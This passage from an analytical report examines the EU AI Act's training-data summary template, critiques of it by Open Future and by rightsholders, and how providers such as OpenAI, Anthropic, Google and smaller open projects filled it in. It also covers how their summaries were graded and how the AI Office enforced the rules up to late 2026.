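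However, this evidence is no stronger than the evidence for most of Open Future's own influence. Rightsholders and NGOs commented in the same round, and the lower dataset threshold went against what companies wanted. The Commission could also have arrived at much of the template just by following recital 107. Lobbying probably made a difference, but the drafts don't show how much.

### Which domains a provider has to list

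Warso devoted the most space to the list of scraped domains. Under the template, providers list the top 10% of all domains by size of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", instead of the separate lists for each modality proposed in January. Warso objected that a provider could read this as permission to publish one combined list, and that the Commission hadn't explained how to compare the size of a text with the size of a video.

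Suppose, for example, that a provider scrapes 1,000 domains, of which 900 supply only text, 80 only images and 20 only video. Separate lists would name 90 text domains, 8 image domains and 2 video domains. A combined list would also name 100 domains, but which ones would depend on the unit of measurement. Images and videos take up far more storage than text, so a ranking by gigabytes could name all 80 image domains and 20 video domains, and no text domains. If the provider counted items instead, with a web page and a film each counting as one, all 100 could be text domains.

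The Commission's wording probably rules out both extremes, since neither is "representative" in any ordinary sense. But a provider could still defend several combinations in between, such as 60 text domains, 30 image domains and 10 video domains, and choose the one that revealed the least. The Commission could have avoided this problem by keeping its January wording or by copying its own rule for public datasets, which applies to each modality separately.

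Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported the same two uncertainties as Open Future in August and wrote that the Commission was preparing further guidance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the requirement simply as the top 10% of all scraped domains, which resolves neither uncertainty.

The template is stricter than the blueprint on the number of domains, though. For a crawl of 10 million text domains, the template's 10% rule requires a list of 1,000,000, while Open Future's formula would have required 500,000 or 100,000, depending on which of its two limits applied. Warso quotes both formulas without mentioning this difference. As a remedy, she proposes a separate top-10% list for each modality, which is more than Open Future originally asked for. The ambiguity affects which domains appear, but it doesn't make the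 list shorter than the blueprint's.

The limit for small and medium-sized companies, however, is still the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so the same crawl would yield only 1,000 names. The final template also extends this relief to models with systemic risk, which the January outline had excluded.

The list also covers only pages that the provider, or someone working for it, has scraped. A provider that downloads Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to list any of the domains in it. Website owners can search Common Crawl for their own pages, but they can't tell from the archive which pages the provider kept after filtering.

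### The dates and the fines

Providers must publish a summary for models they place on the EU market from 2 August 2025 onwards. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. If they can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, they must identify and justify the gaps. This resolves the industry objection about missing collection dates.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's preferred tool, with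 formal powers reserved for when discussions aren't enough.

Warso called the timetable a loophole. The models that dominated the market in July 2025, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, got two more years to comply, and companies might extend this by presenting a new release as an update to an old model. For new models, the obligations would go unenforced for a year. The Danish Rights Alliance soon found an example of this enforcement gap in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without a training-data summary.

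The Act sets the dates, so the AI Office couldn't have closed this loophole by writing a better template. But one of the Commission's instructions widens it. When a provider builds a new version from a model already on the market, the new summary need only cover the additional training data and link to the summary of the original. If the original dates from before August 2025, that earlier summary may not exist until August 2027. A provider could therefore admit that its release is a new model, publish its summary on time, and still disclose nothing about most of the data used to train it.

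### The rightsholders' complaint

On the day Warso's verdict appeared, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the template, the code of practice and the guidelines. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they said the template would not provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training, and called on the Commission to revisit the whole package. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* quotes Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV, who said the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread".

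The federation's further claim that companies can get around their obligations by invoking trade secrets goes too far. The Commission took account of trade secrets when it decided what to ask, and the notice gives providers no general permission to skip a question because the answer is sensitive.

Unlike Open Future, these organisations wanted disclosure work by work, because rightsholders need to know that a company used a particular book before they can license it or sue over it. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, point out that the summaries won't tell rightsholders this, and that nobody independently checks whether a provider respected their opt-outs. They expect the template to favour bulk licences with large publishers and intermediaries over deals with individual creators. Open Future's blueprint would have had largely the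 same effect, since it didn't identify works either.

The two campaigns overlap on small datasets. The Danish Rights Alliance gives the example of Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train its first Llama model. Books3 made up at most 85 gigabytes of about 4.7 terabytes of training text, or less than 2%. If Meta released that model today, it wouldn't have to name Books3. Open Future's blueprint called for a complete list of datasets, which would have included Books3, and a rightsholder who knows that a company used Books3 can look up the titles. When a dataset's contents are public, naming it can thus give rightsholders much of the information that a list of books would.

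The Danish group also worries about books that companies download from pirate libraries such as LibGen. Because no crawler is involved, the group expects providers to report these books under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough. It adds that a list of the largest domains will mostly miss websites in smaller languages such as Danish.

The most useful idea in the Commission's package for an individual website owner was not in the blueprint. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a domain missing from the list. A photographer could get an answer about one small website without the provider publishing millions of domain names. But the recommendation is voluntary, so, as Scannell and colleagues note, providers don't have to reply.

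## What providers published, and what it shows about the verdict

A public summary can be uninformative because the template requires too little or because the provider doesn't supply what it requires. Warso's verdict in July 2025 was mostly about the template's weak questions. In the following months, the more basic problem was that the largest AI companies published no summaries.

### The first models under the new duty

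OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect in August 2025. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November and Mistral with its 3-series models around the start of December. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Warso and Keller quoted the three companies' descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's was a single sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and information provided by users, trainers and researchers. Google and Mistral listed similar categories in the documents that came with their models.

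The template calls for size bands and the names of large public datasets, and none of the three passages contained either, so the template didn't cause the omission. Warso and Keller thought the omission was worse because all three companies had signed the voluntary code of practice. That adds little to their case, because the summary is mandatory for every provider and the European Commission says in its FAQ that the code covers other obligations.

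Warso and Keller suspected that the companies were deliberately delaying. With no enforcement for a year, each company could wait for a competitor to publish first. OpenAI and Google, however, told the press in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, as Blankvoort and colleagues report.

The timing of the later summaries gives more support to Warso's complaint that a year without enforcement would work as a loophole. A summary is due by the day a model goes on the EU market, but in March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) still found none from Google or OpenAI, as they report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Google had published one for Gemini 3 Pro by July, at least three months late. GPT-6 Astra came out a month after enforcement began, and OpenAI dated its summary one day before the release.

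### Would complete summaries look alike?

Warso and Keller also suggested that companies were reluctant to admit the "open secret" that they all use essentially the same public data for core pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If they do, their lists of the top 10% of domains would be nearly identical, and complete summaries wouldn't reveal meaningful trade secrets.

This is hard to reconcile with Open Future's 2024 argument that secrecy about training data gives large companies an advantage, because a company gains nothing by hiding data that its rivals already have. Both claims can be true if the companies use the same public web pages but differ in their licensed archives, user data and data mixtures. But that rather favours the Commission, because its template asks for the most detail where providers supposedly have little to hide. Open Future's blueprint also asked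 about licences and proportions, so the claim that a complete summary contains no real secrets fits the Commission's template much better than the blueprint.

Even the domain lists may not be entirely harmless. Companies can filter similar crawls differently, and the template covers only domains whose content the provider used for training, so any differences between two lists would give competitors some information about each other's filters.

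The summaries published since then support a modest version of the claim. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both name Common Crawl and mention technical material and document-sharing sites. But OpenAI reports more than a million hours each of audio and video, while Anthropic reports neither and says some of its text came from "acquired physical texts".

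Smaller providers differ much more. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven summaries from a dataset he maintains. The Swiss AI Initiative trained its Apertus models on public datasets without running a crawler, and Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed pictures. The specific prediction that domain lists would be nearly identical remains untested because the large companies haven't published them.

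### The first graded summaries

When Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026, they found four, all from small or open projects. They also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, with a structure similar to the template's. To grade these five documents, they broke the template down into 242 metrics. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details became two metrics, one for each. An evaluator scored each metric as 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight on the important questions, and a second person checked the result.

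Each document received an overall score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). "Correct" has a limited meaning here, since outsiders can't check a company's answers against its training data. In its later assessment of GPT-5.5, the group deducted correctness points for problems such as imprecise dates and missing links.

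Apertus scored highest, with 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.30% and 24.54%. Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information, and it left out the section on user data. The low score doesn't prove a breach, because Microsoft hadn't labelled the document as its public summary. It also had until August 2027 to publish one, since it first released Phi-4 in December 2024.

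The study has some limits as a test of Open Future's verdict. Gahntz co-wrote the blueprint, and Mozilla funded the work, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. The scores also measure more than legal compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that go beyond the minimum, so a provider can answer every mandatory question and still lose points.

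High scores can also hide a weakness in the template. Bria's summary earned an A for usefulness, partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data. A photographer whose agency had licensed their pictures to Bria would learn almost nothing from the summary. Similarly, Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 100% for transparency on scraped data because neither team had used a crawler. The Polish project SpeakLeash did use one for its Bielik model, and its usefulness score for that section was only 51.46%.

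In their March article, Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small teams can publish a summary, well-funded companies can too. That surely holds for publishing one at all, but most of the small teams had a much easier form to fill in because they had fewer kinds of data to report.

### From five documents to 80

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the search. On 7 August 2026, the lab reported that it had assessed 39 public summaries and that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64, and 46 models without one. The number of summaries and the number of models without one can both rise because companies keep releasing models.

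Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that this could be legal if OpenAI built Sol from Luna.

The grades differ sharply between projects that are open about their data and the largest companies:

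| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A and A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

An open licence isn't enough to earn a good grade. DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, but its result is close to the open-washing that Keller feared in 2023.

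Enforcement seems to have led more companies to publish summaries. In early August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

### Domains and public datasets

The most serious gap is in the part of the template meant to help website owners. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Reddit, for instance, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no scraped domains listed in Anthropic's summaries.

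The August finding still held for OpenAI in September. Its GPT-6 Astra summary fills the field for the most relevant domain names with kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", without naming any sites. Anthropic's July summary for Claude Opus 5 does the same, adding only that the sites include ones ending in .com, .org and .net, which rules out very little of the web. The finding covered only the summaries the lab had found by August, so a smaller provider may have published a proper list since.

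Providers are mostly at fault here, but the Commission gave them an excuse. It says in a footnote to its explanatory notice that the template requires domain names such as "example.com", and in its FAQ it promises a list of the top 10%. But the main text of the notice asks for the names in a "summarised narrative form", and the field is called a "summary". A provider could argue that describing its sources is enough. That argument is weak, because a summary of domain names should include some domain names, but a clearer instruction would have ruled it out.

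Warso had worried about ambiguity over combining text, images and video in one list, but this hasn't mattered so far because the large providers don't publish any list.

The AI Accountability Lab's grades understate the problem. In the lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI scored 73.11% for transparency on scraped data even though it hadn't properly provided the domains. The same section scored 24.1% for usefulness, which is closer to how a website owner would judge it.

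OpenAI and Anthropic name their crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so a website owner who has kept server logs can check for visits. The dates are less helpful. OpenAI gives its collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. It may have included older material that others collected, but it doesn't explain the early start date in its summary.

OpenAI's answer on public datasets also looks incomplete. The company says it used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but it names only Common Crawl, for text. The template's 3% threshold lets a provider name no datasets in a modality only if it used at least 34. So OpenAI either used 34 or more public datasets for each of images, audio and video, or left out names it had to give. The complete list that Open Future wanted would have shown which is true, but under the Commission's threshold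 only the AI Office can find out.

Naming Common Crawl isn't very informative either. The archive comes in dated versions, and the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers don't say which ones they used. A publisher therefore can't look up which of its pages were in the copy a company downloaded.

### The size bands

Warso's complaint about the size bands has held up best, and the problem comes entirely from the template. Of the eleven models that Maynard compared in July 2026, six were in the top band for text (more than 10 trillion tokens), five were in the middle band, and none was in the lowest. SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, is in the top band with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The sample is small, and three of the five models in the middle band are versions of Phi, but the bands don't separate models of very different sizes.

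The top band has no upper limit, so the ranges will become even less informative as training sets grow. In Maynard's example in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a model trained on 12 trillion tokens falls in the same band as one trained on 50 trillion. The Commission itself called the ranges "very broad" in the explanatory notice. Providers can be more precise if they choose, as Bria was when it reported figures of up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images.

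A researcher who wants to compare training sets learns very little from the bands. They do less harm to a film-maker, who mostly needs to know whether a company trained on video and where the video came from, since a more exact number of hours would hardly help with either. The same part of the form shows whether a company trained on video, and on this OpenAI and Google differ from Anthropic and most of the open projects.

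### Private data and processing

OpenAI's answer on private datasets shows how general the permitted descriptions can be. OpenAI says it worked with third parties to obtain "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" and that it accesses the data legally. It used the same two sentences for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, changing only the model's name. Someone whose personal data came from a data broker can't learn anything from this answer. The lab marked OpenAI down for leaving out recommended details, but the Commission couldn't insist on much more unless it first asked for more.

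OpenAI's answer on licensed data is a clearer case of a provider avoiding a question. Anthropic answered yes to the yes-or-no question about commercial licences. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote about broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

Anthropic's answer on illegal content is close to the empty one Warso had predicted. It lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" but doesn't say what any of them removes. This vagueness is largely the template's fault, because the question asks only for a general description. OpenAI names some methods, such as matching files against known illegal material, but says only that its measures "may include" them. That wording was OpenAI's own choice, and it leaves readers unsure whether the company used these methods at all.

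Researchers can't use either summary to study how filtering affected different groups of people, which supports Warso's strongest objection. The companies could leave out the information needed for such a study without breaking any rule.

Anthropic's sentence about physical texts shows another limit of the template. Because the sentence appears under "other sources", an author can learn that Anthropic used printed works but not whose works they were. Open Future's blueprint would at least have required the dataset's name and size.

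The questions about user data work better, because customers can act on the answers by changing their settings. OpenAI says it may train on what people do in ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings, and Anthropic says it uses chats and coding sessions when users allow it or send feedback. On synthetic data, OpenAI names three of its own models, as the template requires. Anthropic mentions only types of model, such as "large language models", but should have named any that were on the market.

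### Enforcement since August 2026

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who wrote it and represents providers as a lawyer, describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the recipients included developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies, which Virkkunen didn't name, had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

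If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. According to Virkkunen, the copyright requests went to companies that had stayed silent. A provider that published a vague summary and answered its emails may not have received one.

Later reports contain little about the summaries. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), but the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that the newsletter highlights were about safety incidents. The public record up to early December contains no fine or corrective order over a training-data summary.

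The AI Office could fix some of the problems without changing any rules. Under the explanatory notice, it can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and request corrections, so it could already ask OpenAI and Anthropic for their domain lists. It could also make the summaries easier to find. Under the FAQ, providers are supposed to publish them prominently and alongside their models, but the lab found OpenAI's on a general help page and came across several others almost by accident.

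Narrower size bands or better questions about filtering would require a new template. The Commission had kept the option of reviewing the template before enforcement began, but OpenAI's September summary still uses the bands from July 2025. The AI Omnibus changes listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* concern high-risk systems and AI-generated sexual content, not the summary.

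In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) propose several improvements to the template, including more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain, and a central portal for all the summaries. These would make the summaries easier to find and compare. But none of the proposals would add exact sizes, a complete list of datasets or an account of filtering, which were Open Future's main demands.

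Rightsholders may get another opportunity through copyright law. In May 2026 the Commission began asking whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a targeted legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.
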